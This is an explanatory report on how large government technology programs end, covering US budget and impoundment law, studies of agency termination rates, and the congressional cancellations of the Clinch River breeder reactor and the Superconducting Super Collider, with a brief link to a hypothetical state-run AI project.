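# Cancellations of Large State Technology Programs and What Made Them Possible

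## What large state technology programs are and how they can end

A large state technology program is a named government effort to develop or build a technology, with its own budget and managers. Such programs have produced nuclear reactors, moon rockets, fighter aircraft and high-speed railways, as well as many machines that were never finished. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for the US Congress, reviews the costliest American weapon programs every year, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covered 104 of them. The Defense Department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion on its most expensive systems. A major program now takes over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. In Britain, *Lessons learned* (2025), a review by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists 227 projects in the government's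 portfolio of its largest and riskiest projects in March 2024, with a combined whole-life cost of £834 billion.

A twelve-year program in the United States spans three presidential terms and six Congresses. A program that long needs the consent of people who were not in office when it began. In most countries they have to renew it in each budget, which gives opponents many chances to stop it. The program also has time to gain institutional backers, meaning the agencies, contractors, legislators, regions and professions that benefit from it and can defend it. Institutional momentum is the tendency of a program to continue because of its backers, its past spending and the cost of stopping.

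### How a program is approved and built

In an American weapon program, the military identifies a need, gets a budget, and then develops or buys the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. The first step is changing because the Secretary of Defense ordered in November 2025 that the old process for setting requirements be dismantled. A program's sponsor is the agency or official that asks for the money and answers for it.

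Sponsors seldom build the system themselves. They hire a prime contractor, one company responsible for the whole system, which in turn hires subcontractors for parts such as the engines, software and castings. Development comes first, with designs, prototypes and tests. At set points called milestones, a designated official decides whether the program may go on to the next phase. Milestone C typically opens procurement, the buying of finished units, but Congress can fund slow-to-make components well before that under a separate contract (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so some money is committed to units that have not yet been ordered.

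Contracting spreads a program's work across many businesses and workers. The company building High Speed Two (HS2), a British railway, counted 3,300 businesses in its supply chain in December 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that contractors and subcontractors did the work of 187,920 full-time staff in fiscal 2024 on the contracts that the US Army must report, which cover services but not factory production.

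Programs also tend to commit money early. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes this to a budget process that rewards the Defense Department for awarding large development contracts quickly and committing funds before another program can take them. The Navy, for example, exercised contract options worth more than $3.4 billion for six Constellation-class frigates before it had finished the ship's basic and functional design.

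### The yearly budget

Work on a US federal budget starts about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on October 1. Agencies send their requests to the president's Office of Management and Budget roughly 13 months ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). Examiners cut or revise the requests and return them, and an agency that disagrees can appeal, in some cases to the president. The finished budget is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. It is only a set of recommendations, but a program's sponsor can lose the administration's support for it before Congress receives the budget.

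Congress then acts through two kinds of law. An authorization permits a program. GAO's *Federal Budget* (2025) defines it as legislation that "establishes and continues the operation of a federal program or agency". An appropriation gives the program the authority to commit the Treasury to payments. Authorization usually comes first, but *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023) traces that order to House and Senate rules. No constitutional or statutory rule requires a specific authorization of appropriations before the appropriation itself. Congress may therefore leave an authorized program without money or fund one whose authorization has lapsed, so anyone who wants to stop a program in Congress has to stop its appropriation.

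Each chamber has twelve subcommittees that each draft one of the regular appropriations bills. The House and Senate must pass identical text, and where their versions differ they can appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to negotiate a single version. Leaders sometimes skip the formal committee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the heads of the two armed services committees settled the defense authorization for fiscal 2026 between themselves. Either way, negotiators can restore a program that one chamber has voted to end. The president may then sign the bill or veto it. A veto rejects the whole bill unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override, so the president can't use it to remove a single program and keep the rest.

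Congress has enacted all the regular appropriations bills on time only four times since fiscal 1977, most recently for fiscal 1997. When it misses the deadline, it passes continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that typically extend funding at the previous year's rate and forbid agencies to start anything new. Existing programs therefore usually keep their funding during a deadlock, while new ones have to wait.

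Impoundment is a refusal by the executive to spend money that the legislature has appropriated. GAO (2025) also counts delays in spending. President Nixon's refusals led Congress to pass the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under that law, a president who wants to cancel funds must send Congress a request, called a "rescission", and may hold the money back for 45 days while Congress considers it. If Congress has not passed a bill by then, the executive must release the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974*. A "deferral" under the same law only postpones spending. Presidents had sent 243 such messages by early 2025, all but four of them by 2002.

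The extent of the president's power under the law is now in dispute. In 2025 President Trump sent a request so near the end of the fiscal year that $4.9 billion in foreign aid expired before the 45 days were up. This was the first "pocket rescission" in nearly 50 years (Freking, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, Associated Press, 2026). The Supreme Court let it go ahead but stated in its order that it was not making a final ruling on the merits (*Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says*, Roll Call, 2026). On September 25, 2026, Trump did the same with about $810 million in domestic spending. Four days later, GAO concluded in its legal decision *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the act permits only temporary withholding. The White House budget director, Russ Vought, dismissed the finding as partisan.

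The money at issue was mostly for aid, health, education and social services. Nobody has tried a pocket rescission on a large technology program backed by contractors. Timing one would be harder, because Congress can make money available for several years and a pocket rescission works only when funds are about to lapse.

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet normally commands the majority that votes the money, so the main dispute over a program is within the government, between the sponsoring department and the finance ministry. British governments approve a project's whole-life cost but commit funds only for a shorter period, often one spending review, so later ministers can cut its funding. In a one-party state such as the Soviet Union, the party leadership decided whether to start a program, how much to spend on it and when to end it. Ministries, design bureaus and the military lobbied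 for their projects in private, and the losers had no independent legislature, court or press to turn to.

### Cancellation and the other endings

Cancellation is a deliberate decision to end a program before it has done what it was set up to do. A clear example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress voted to stop in 1993, when part of its tunnel had already been dug. Most endings fit the definition less well, and the press reports several similar outcomes as cancellations.

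| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Completion | The program does what it was set up to do, then closes |
| Expiry | Its legal authority or money runs out on a date fixed earlier, and nobody renews it |
| Cap on numbers | The state buys fewer units than it planned and keeps the ones it has |
| Deferral | The government postpones work or spending and intends to resume |
| Downsizing | The program loses money or goals, but the organization stays in being |
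| Renaming | The program gets a new name or mission while much of its staff, money or technical work continues |
| Revival | A cancelled program, or its central technology, returns under a later decision |

The different ways a program can end are often hard to tell apart in practice. The Defense Department capped production of the F-22 fighter in 2009, which was much like a cancellation for the workers who built it, but the Air Force still flies the aircraft. The Saturn rocket began as an Army project in the late 1950s and stopped being one in 1960 because the rocket and its engineers had moved to NASA. The Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile-defense program, was renamed in 1993, but much of its work continued. A pocket rescission looks like funding that simply expired, but it is a deliberate decision to let the money lapse.

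Recent cases are also hard to classify. The US Navy planned 20 Constellation-class frigates, but in November 2025 it stopped work on four of the six under contract. The other two remained under construction and under review, and the Navy now plans a different frigate, its third attempt at a small warship. When the British government cancelled the second phase of HS2 in 2023, the first phase went on, so the decision downsized the railway as a whole. British ministers also cancelled two competitions to build carbon capture plants, in 2011 and 2016. The technology was revived once the country had a net-zero emissions target that seemed to require it.

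Even when a program is cancelled outright, the need for it can remain. In April 2026 the Space Force terminated OCX, a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion. The satellites still need ground control, so the Space Force will upgrade the old system. Whether a program has ended depends on whether one means its name, organization, technology or purpose, and a program can lose its name while the rest stays largely intact.

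A government can end a contract without ending the program, for example to replace one company with another. US government contracts generally allow termination for convenience, which means the government can end a contract even when the contractor is not at fault, paying for work done but not for lost future profit. In a 2008 report on weapon contracts, GAO argued that past spending should not drive the decision to end a contract or a program, since the government must pay costs already incurred whether it stops or not. But the National Audit Office observes that sunk costs make cancellation harder to accept.

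### Who can stop a program

Several kinds of actor can end a large state technology program. A legislature can refuse to fund it or forbid the work by law. The executive can drop it from the budget request, veto the bill that funds it, or try to impound (withhold) money the legislature has approved. The sponsor can give up on its own program, as the Space Force did with OCX when it lost confidence that the system would arrive in time to be useful. A sponsor's withdrawal may damage the backers most, because they lose the office that was supposed to make their case. A treaty partner can agree with the state to outlaw a test or weapon that the program depends on.

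Courts rule on whether a particular step was lawful, and opponents of HS2 used judicial reviews to challenge the railway. But a court can also protect a program from people trying to end it. States and grant recipients sued over the September 2026 rescissions to keep the money flowing, and by October 2 one judge had paused the deadline for cancelling $56 million in housing counseling grants, as reported in Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026).

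An accident, a failed test or a leaked cost estimate cannot end a program unless one of these actors takes it up. Such an event is a trigger, which sets off the cancellation of a program that other conditions had already made vulnerable. Triggers and conditions are easy to confuse afterwards because a trigger happens on a known date and is usually photographed.

Anyone trying to cancel a program has to overcome opposition from the people who depend on it. GAO's *Canceled DOD Programs* (2014) found that the loss of one major weapon program can disrupt the schedules and budgets of related programs and hurt suppliers and local economies. In *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977), the policy scholar Peter deLeon wrote that termination was "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult" that scholars had few cases to study. There are now more cases, and they can help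 show under what conditions a legislature, an executive, a sponsor, a treaty partner or a court prevails over a program's institutional backers. They can also help us judge whether those conditions would hold for a state-run AI project, in which a government directed and largely paid for the development of the most capable AI, in its own laboratories or through contracts with companies.

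## Why programs with backers tend to continue, and how often they end anyway

A large program takes a little money from each of many people and pays large sums to a few. Suppose one costs $1.5 billion a year in a country with 150 million taxpayers. Each taxpayer pays about $10 a year, too little for most to write to a legislator about. A company with a third of the work would lose $500 million a year if the program ended. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake per member organize far more easily than large groups with little at stake per member. So hearings draw the program's backers but few of the people who would save $10. Organized opponents tend to have their own stake, such as another agency that wants the same money.

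### Contracts in many districts

An American program with all its work in one town could count on support from perhaps one representative and two senators. The prime contractor can gain more supporters by choosing subcontractors elsewhere. Each new supplier gives another legislator jobs to defend, and that legislator can trade votes with colleagues who have no jobs at stake. The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors, had suppliers in more than 40 states. Spreading the work can make a program more expensive, but the extra cost falls on taxpayers, who were already not following the program.

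The influence of local contracts is easy to overstate. In a 1990 study of congressional votes on strategic weapons, the political scientist James Lindsay found that ideology predicted the votes much better than local contracts did. Contracts probably matter most to legislators who have no strong view of the weapon.

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), by the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll, applies this kind of reasoning to research. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that legislators seek to benefit their own districts. Early research has little political appeal of this kind, since it employs small teams in a few places and produces results long after the next election. A prototype or demonstration plant has much more, because spending jumps and contracts go out to many districts. Politicians therefore have a reason to start building before the research has settled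 whether the technology will work. If it later proves not to work, the program already has the most defenders it will ever have.

Cohen and Noll examined six programs: an American supersonic airliner, NASA's experimental communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the Clinch River reactor, synthetic fuels and solar cells. They judged the satellites a success and saw real progress in solar cells, yet the government cut back both. They considered the other four programs failures, and these absorbed far more money. Congress eventually stopped the airliner, the reactor and the synthetic fuels, so regional politics seems to have delayed those cancellations without preventing them. Six hand-picked cases can't establish how common the pattern is.

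### Low estimates and money already spent

Sponsors competing for money and companies bidding for contracts both have a reason to give low first estimates. Say a finished system would be worth $6 billion to the government. The sponsor estimates the cost at $4 billion and wins approval. The true cost is $10 billion, but this only comes out after the government has spent $5 billion. Finishing will now cost another $5 billion and produce something worth $6 billion, so it makes sense to continue, even though the whole program costs more than it is worth.

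The program in this example continued because the cost estimate was too low, not because anyone fell for the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money that can't be recovered. If the true cost had come out after $3 billion was spent, $7 billion would have remained to be paid, and the government should have stopped. An honest estimate is therefore more useful the earlier it arrives, and a program's backers gain by delaying it.

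Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Actual costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects and were 28% higher on average. They argued that honest error would produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and concluded that promoters were misrepresenting the costs. Optimism could also produce a one-sided pattern without any lying, but the effect on a later decision to cancel is the same in either case.

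### Escalation of commitment

People may also put more into a failing choice because they made it themselves, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played the financial officer of a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that an earlier officer had chosen. Staw then told the students that five years had passed and gave them either good or bad results for the chosen division. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

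Students who had made the first choice themselves and then received bad results gave their division an average of about $13 million, compared with between $8 million and $10 million in the other three groups. Neither responsibility for the choice nor bad results had much effect alone.

Later results are mixed. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek reported little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons with 365 people on advertising and product-design decisions. But a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that personal responsibility and sunk costs increased commitment. The effect is probably real but depends a good deal on the setting, and results from students dividing imaginary money may not apply to a ministry with an actual budget.

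Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers had changed. The new managers had not made the loans. They may also have wanted the losses to be recorded under their predecessors, a motive that new ministers and presidents also have.

### Careers and the price of stopping

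Some backers own no part of a contractor but have careers that depend on the program. An engineer who has spent fifteen years on one type of reactor has skills that lose much of their value if the government abandons it, and a generation of scientists may have planned their careers around one machine. These people also tend to know the most about the program, so officials who want an independent judgment of whether it can work may have trouble finding qualified people with no stake in it.

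How much this loyalty prolongs programs is hard to measure. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) would have liked to include each agency's support among interest groups in their statistics. But they had more than 6,500 agency-years to cover, one for each year of each agency's life, and might have needed a separate measurement for every one.

Stopping also costs money. Carpenter and Lewis list severance pay, relocation, job-search help for employees and spending to win over other politicians. If the agency's work still has to be done, the government must pay someone else to do it. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, testified that most of its programs would continue anyway. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier proposal from the Reagan years, which had estimated the savings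 at $3.5 million, all from closing the secretary's office. O'Leary was defending her department, but the same problem arises whenever the government still needs what a canceled program was meant to provide, as with the GPS control system.

DeLeon gave six reasons in 1977 for the long life of government bodies and policies:

- Intellectual reluctance: officials would rather design something new than admit that something old has failed.
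- Institutional permanence: people build organizations to last.
- Dynamic conservatism: an organization that has reached its goal, or lost it, finds another one.
- Anti-termination coalitions: groups inside and outside the organization join to defend it.
- Legal obstacles: employees and beneficiaries have rights that slow an ending down.
- High start-up costs: opponents have to spend political capital before they can even begin, and often need a replacement policy ready.

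As a remedy, deLeon suggested giving agencies incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the bad ones. For that to work, an agency would presumably have to keep some of the money it saved. If the savings go to a rival, the agency has a strong reason to keep a bad program going.

DeLeon's *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination* (1983) gives cost, inefficiency and political ideology as the usual grounds for ending a program, with ideology apparently the most important. DeLeon's *Afterward* (1997) looks back at the Republican campaign of the 1990s to eliminate selected programs and concludes that termination was still not easy, especially when unlikely allies united out of self-interest to prevent it.

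### Are government bodies immortal?

Politicians have long said that government programs hardly ever end. Senator James F. Byrnes called a federal bureau "the nearest earthly approach to immortality" in 1933, and Ronald Reagan used a version of the line in 1964, according to the Cato Institute's *Who said*. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested the idea in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He checked 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that only 27 had gone by 1973.

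*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) gives the share of agencies that ended as 15%. Other summaries divide the same 27 agencies by a total of 421, which gives about 6%. The larger total includes agencies created after 1923 that still existed in 1973, which had survived by definition.

Kaufman's sample is seriously flawed because it omits short-lived agencies that opened and closed between his two lists. An agency that began in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, appears on neither. Lewis (2002) points this out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* and adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be more likely to survive than others. Kaufman himself said that the selection favored continuity.

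Lewis instead collected federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from the official *United States Government Manual*, whose appendix lists discontinued agencies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. Carpenter and Lewis later removed temporary agencies and some that had been wrongly included, which left 398 agencies and 227 endings, or 57%.

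A yearly rate makes the studies easier to compare. For the later three, it is the number of endings divided by the number of agency-years. For Kaufman's study, it has to be calculated from the share of agencies that survived 50 years.

| Study | Agencies | Ended | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | 0.3% | 94% |
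| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 251 by 1997 | 3.8% | 46% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 from the same period | 227 by 1997 | 3.6% | 48% |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 | 2.5% | 60% |

The last column is calculated from the yearly risk of ending. Carpenter and Lewis counted 227 endings in 6,299 agency-years, which is a yearly risk of 227 ÷ 6,299, or 0.036. An agency therefore has a 0.964 chance of surviving any one year, and its chance of surviving 20 in a row is 0.964²⁰, or 0.48. The risk looks negligible in any single budget, but at that rate about half of agencies end within 20 years.

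The risk varies from year to year, although the calculation assumes it is constant. Boin and colleagues studied the agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found an average annual termination rate of 2.5%. At a constant rate, 60% of the agencies would have reached age 20, but 54% did not last past age 12. Those that survived the early years tended to last, and 20 of the 63 survived for at least 50 years.

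### Age, party and money

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1967 that an agency is weakest just after its birth and gets safer every year as it gathers supporters. A rival theory holds that it is safest at first, while the coalition that created it is still in power. Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of termination rises at first and then falls, which fits neither theory. The risk peaks at about five years in their raw data and between years 5 and 12 in their main statistical models. The raw data also have a second bump at 28 years, which may come from the small number of agencies that old.

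Carpenter and Lewis attribute the peak to politicians gradually learning whether a new agency will do its job. The evidence comes from occasional scandals and failures. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so politicians have reason to wait for more evidence. After some years the bad agencies' failures have become clear, and politicians close them. Most of the agencies that remain have not failed badly. The curve fits this account, but Carpenter and Lewis did not test whether closures followed scandals, and they could not rule out that rising operating costs produce the same curve.

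Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of being ended was 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. A new majority in the House made no reliable difference by itself. The risk is highest for an agency that began under one party's full control and then faces full control by the other. Lewis puts the increase in that case at 236%, but that figure seems to come from adding effects that should be multiplied in this kind of model. Multiplying the published coefficients gives a risk nearly five times as high.

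*After Enactment* (2010), by Berry, Burden and Howell, is the closest of these studies to the subject because it examines programs instead of agencies. They tracked spending on all 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They too found that programs are far from permanent, and that a program is in more danger when the partisan makeup of Congress has moved away from that of the enacting Congress.

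The New Deal agencies complicate this. Boin and colleagues found that 83% of those that ended did so when Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut the bureaucracy, abolished none of them. This is partly because several agencies existed to relieve the Depression, and Democrats closed them once the emergency had passed. These agencies lasted only eight years on average.

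Lewis found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, since a president can usually undo an executive order without Congress. Agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end in wartime as in peacetime, because presidents reorganize the government to fight.

More surprisingly, agencies were less likely to be closed when the budget deficit was large. Carpenter and Lewis had predicted this, reasoning that closing an agency costs money in the short run, which a government in deficit lacks. The result is weaker than the one for party control. When they allowed for the number of new agencies created each year, it lost statistical significance in one of their three models and was borderline in the other two. Still, it does not support the common belief that tight budgets lead to closures.

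### What counts as an ending

In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. The same Congress ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis counts both as endings, because his definition includes an agency that changes its name, location and functions even if its staff stay on. Boin and colleagues also count mergers and splits. Many of the endings in these studies would therefore be renamings in the sense used here, and the true rate of cancellation must be lower than the table suggests, though nobody has worked out by how much.

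Counting agencies can also produce the opposite error, missing a program's cancellation because its agency survives. The Space Force, for example, still existed after it cancelled its control system for GPS.

These studies mostly leave out large technology projects. Lewis excluded programs too small to be listed in the government manual, and educational and research institutions, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's planetary probes. Berry, Burden and Howell covered only domestic programs, so they excluded weapons. Grant programs also have no half-built machine to finish and seldom have a prime contractor. The effects of party control and legal basis may well carry over to technology projects, but applying the yearly rates to a reactor or a rocket would require other evidence.

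There are at least some counts of cancelled weapons programs. A review that Gilbert Decker and Louis Wagner led for the US Army in 2011 found that the Army had terminated 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010, and that every year since 1996 it had spent more than $1 billion on programs it later cancelled. Also in 2011, Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, estimated that the Defense Department had spent $46 billion on a dozen programs it cancelled over the previous decade.

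To calculate an annual rate from the Army's 22 cancellations, we need to know how many programs it was running. If we assume, without a count, that it had about 25 major programs under way in an average year, the rate would be roughly 4% a year, close to the rate for agencies. At 4%, a program that needs 12 years to deliver anything has about a 60% chance of lasting that long.

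## Cancellation by a legislature: Clinch River and the Superconducting Super Collider

A legislature cancels a program when a majority will no longer vote to fund it, even though the president wants to continue. In the United States, losing one chamber can be enough. The Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee ended this way in 1983, and the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas in 1993. Both were multibillion-dollar Department of Energy projects backed by powerful legislators, and both had survived earlier attempts to stop them. Those earlier votes make it possible to check whether the usual explanations for the cancellations were already true in years when Congress kept funding the projects.

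### How a breeder reactor works

Ordinary reactors run mainly on uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. A breeder reactor converts uranium-238 into plutonium, which can be used as fuel.

The core at Clinch River was to contain plutonium fuel, with a "blanket" of uranium-238 around it. When a plutonium atom splits, it gives off heat and two or three neutrons. One of these neutrons splits another plutonium atom and keeps the reaction going. Uranium-238 atoms in the blanket absorb other neutrons and turn into plutonium. *Greater Abundance* (Camp 2017) gives the expected breeding ratio as 1.24, meaning the reactor would make 124 atoms of plutonium for every 100 it used up. A chemical plant could then extract the new plutonium for use as fuel.

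A breeder gets far more energy out of uranium than an ordinary reactor does, but it costs more to build. It is usually cooled with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that the French, who led the field, said their breeder cost at least 2.28 times as much as a comparable ordinary reactor. Fuel made up only 10% to 20% of the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor, so uranium had to become extremely expensive before a breeder would save money.

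That seemed likely in the late 1960s, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran nuclear research, expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000. It had 103 (Sokolski, 2019, *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*). Congress authorized a demonstration breeder in 1970. The early cost estimate was $400 million, of which electric utilities and other companies promised $257 million.

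### Carter's failed attempt to stop it

By 1977 the estimated cost of the Clinch River breeder reactor had passed $2.2 billion. Industry's contribution had hardly changed, so the federal share had grown from $250 million to $2 billion. In April, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would halt construction. He feared that a trade in plutonium would help more countries build nuclear weapons, and he hoped that other governments would give up breeders too. The White House's *Veto—S. 1811* (1977) adds that the forecast growth in nuclear power by 2000 had fallen to a third of what planners expected in 1970.

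Carter first tried to curtail the project on executive authority alone. In May 1977 the administration told Congress that it was deferring $31.8 million and would reduce the project to design work. Elmer Staats, the head of GAO, ruled in June that the president had no legal authority to carry out this plan. In *Deferral of Appropriations for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project*, Staats (1977) accepted the temporary withholding of money but rejected the reduction to design work, because the law authorized building and operating a reactor.

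Staats also considered what would happen if officials stopped work in July and Congress voted in December to resume it. The agency in charge estimated that the interruption would add between $346 million and $1.3 billion, depending on whether the plant needed a new license or a new site. Continuing work until December and then stopping would add only about $61 million. By stopping work before Congress voted, the administration could have made the project too expensive to restart.

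Carter did not have the votes in Congress either. In July 1977 the Senate voted 49 to 38 against an amendment to wind the project down, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 275* (1977). The House defeated a similar attempt by 246 to 162, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor I* (1977), part of the League of Conservation Voters' yearly scorecard. Camp attributes the project's support to fear of another energy crisis after the 1973 oil embargo and to legislators' habit of backing each other's local projects. White House aides had expected Senator Frank Church of Idaho to oppose the breeder on environmental grounds, but he became one of its leading defenders. The aides attributed this to $500 million in related research money for Idaho.

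In November Carter vetoed the bill authorizing the year's spending on the reactor. Congress put $80 million for it into a much larger appropriation, which Carter signed early in 1978 to save the other programs in it. The missing authorization did not stop the project. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* says the project's backers used GAO's ruling to argue that the original law still stood and that Congress would have to pass a specific law to end the project.

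As a compromise, the administration then offered to pay for a study of a different breeder and keep 90% of the Clinch River design team at work. Marilyn Lloyd, who represented the site in the House, suspected that the offer was a stalling tactic, and the House rejected it. Even the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 did not help Carter, and a month later the House science committee voted to begin construction.

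GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) called the situation a stalemate. Each year Carter asked for no construction money, and the House put money for the reactor into a bill that was too important to veto. Meanwhile, the site had not been cleared, and a factory in Indiana was finishing a 470-ton reactor vessel that would go straight into storage. GAO advised Congress to continue the project, partly because $674 million would otherwise be wasted, but it rejected this kind of sunk-cost reasoning in its 2008 report.

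### How the majority disappeared

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 on a promise to cut spending, but he supported the Clinch River reactor. Camp sees this as a favor to Howard Baker of Tennessee, the new Senate majority leader, whose help Reagan needed to pass tax cuts. Despite both men's support, the project began to lose votes.

In May 1981 the House science committee voted 22 to 18 against the administration's funding request for the reactor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. The full House approved the money anyway. In November the Senate kept the project's funding intact by 48 to 46. That vote was on cutting the year's money by half, according to LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981), so some senators who wanted to cut the project may not have been ready to end it.

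House leaders avoided a vote on Clinch River in September 1982 by passing a stopgap spending law that allowed no amendments. They could not do so again in December, and on December 14 the House voted 217 to 196 to delete all of the project's funding except the money for closing it down (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 775*, 1982). Two days later the Senate restored the funding by 49 to 48. The final compromise paid for engineering and site preparation but not for construction, according to LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1982).

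Opponents hurried because they expected the project to become unstoppable once builders had poured concrete and hired more than 4,000 construction workers. In 1983 Baker announced plans to retire from the Senate. In June the Senate passed the annual energy appropriation without money for the reactor. Its backers made a last attempt to fund it through an amendment to another spending bill, but the Senate killed the amendment by 56 to 40 on October 26. Reagan still wanted the reactor, but neither chamber would fund it.

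Sokolski, who worked for a senator leading the opposition, writes that the 16 deciding votes all came from former supporters, but 16 was the margin of defeat. Since the previous December, the project had lost nine votes and its opponents had gained eight. A week before the vote, commentators on a national television program still predicted that the reactor would survive.

### What changed senators' minds

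The economic case for the breeder had collapsed. By 1982 official forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 2000 had dropped from 1,500 gigawatts to 105, according to England. Prospectors had also found large, cheap deposits of uranium in Canada and Australia. Even in the most favorable study England cites, a breeder could compete only if uranium reached $188 a pound, more than ten times the price at the time. Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982) quotes a congressional review's conclusion that breeders were unlikely to be economic before 2020.

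The cost kept rising. The official estimate was about $3.6 billion by late 1982. GAO's estimate was $8.8 billion because it included costs that the Energy Department left out, above all the interest on the money the government would have to borrow. Sokolski plotted the official forecasts from 1971 to 1983 and found that they always put the reactor at least seven years and $2.1 billion from completion. He had the graph printed in the Congressional Record, and he says that for once the other side did not reply.

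Because industry's contribution was fixed, the government had to pay for each cost increase. The companies had promised 64% of the first estimate, but by 1981 their share had fallen to 9%. Congress demanded a plan for raising more private money, which led to the October 1983 amendment. It would have provided $1.5 billion in federal money if private investors supplied the other $1 billion needed to finish the plant.

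The debate in the Congressional Record (1983) shows how little risk those investors would have taken. The government could promise to repay them with interest if the project was not completed, was not licensed or was "terminated at any time". It could also guarantee the revenue to repay their loans and compensate them if tax law changed. The Congressional Budget Office told Congress that the plan would cost more than paying for the plant directly. It would also have made cancelling the project later more expensive, since Congress would have had to repay $1 billion plus interest.

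The opposition had also broadened since 1977, when it consisted largely of environmentalists and Democrats worried about nuclear weapons. By 1982 the National Taxpayers Union and the Heritage Foundation were working with environmental groups, and 36 Republicans and 55 Democrats in the House had together asked Reagan to withdraw the money. Conservatives who favored nuclear power could now oppose the breeder without seeming to side with the antinuclear movement.

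Some of their motives were less principled. Sokolski, who worked at Heritage in 1981, says he won over its research director by pointing out that the reactor was in the home state of Baker, a moderate whom Heritage disliked. He is describing his own victory 36 years later and may exaggerate Heritage's part, but *Science* reported at the time that conservatives wanted to punish Baker for a 1982 tax increase. Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, had already opposed the reactor on free-market grounds as a congressman in the 1970s.

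Sokolski also describes a 1982 Energy Department film in which concrete exploded on contact with hot sodium. An unnamed Senate aide told him that several members switched after hearing about it. This evidence is thin, but it might help explain why the Senate vote was so lopsided.

The project still had its backers on the day of the final vote, when Senator James McClure put into the record a list of 38 supporting organizations, including the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, the US Chamber of Commerce and more than a dozen building-trades unions.

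### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a scientific instrument with no commercial purpose. It was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around an 87-kilometer underground ring and collide them at 20 times the energy of any existing machine. Physicists hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the theory of how other particles get their mass, and perhaps things no theory had predicted.

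Reagan approved the Super Collider in 1987, when its estimated cost was about $4.4 billion. The estimate rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.25 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion in 1993. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) attributes about $2 billion of the increase to a redesign of the ring's roughly 10,000 magnets. Managers could have avoided that expense by building a smaller, less powerful ring, but refused. The early estimates also omitted almost $1.1 billion in foreseeable costs, including $500 million for the detectors that would record the collisions.

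Congress voted on the collider repeatedly. In 1991 the House kept it by a wide margin. The next two years went differently:

| Date | Chamber | To continue | To end |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 |
| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 |

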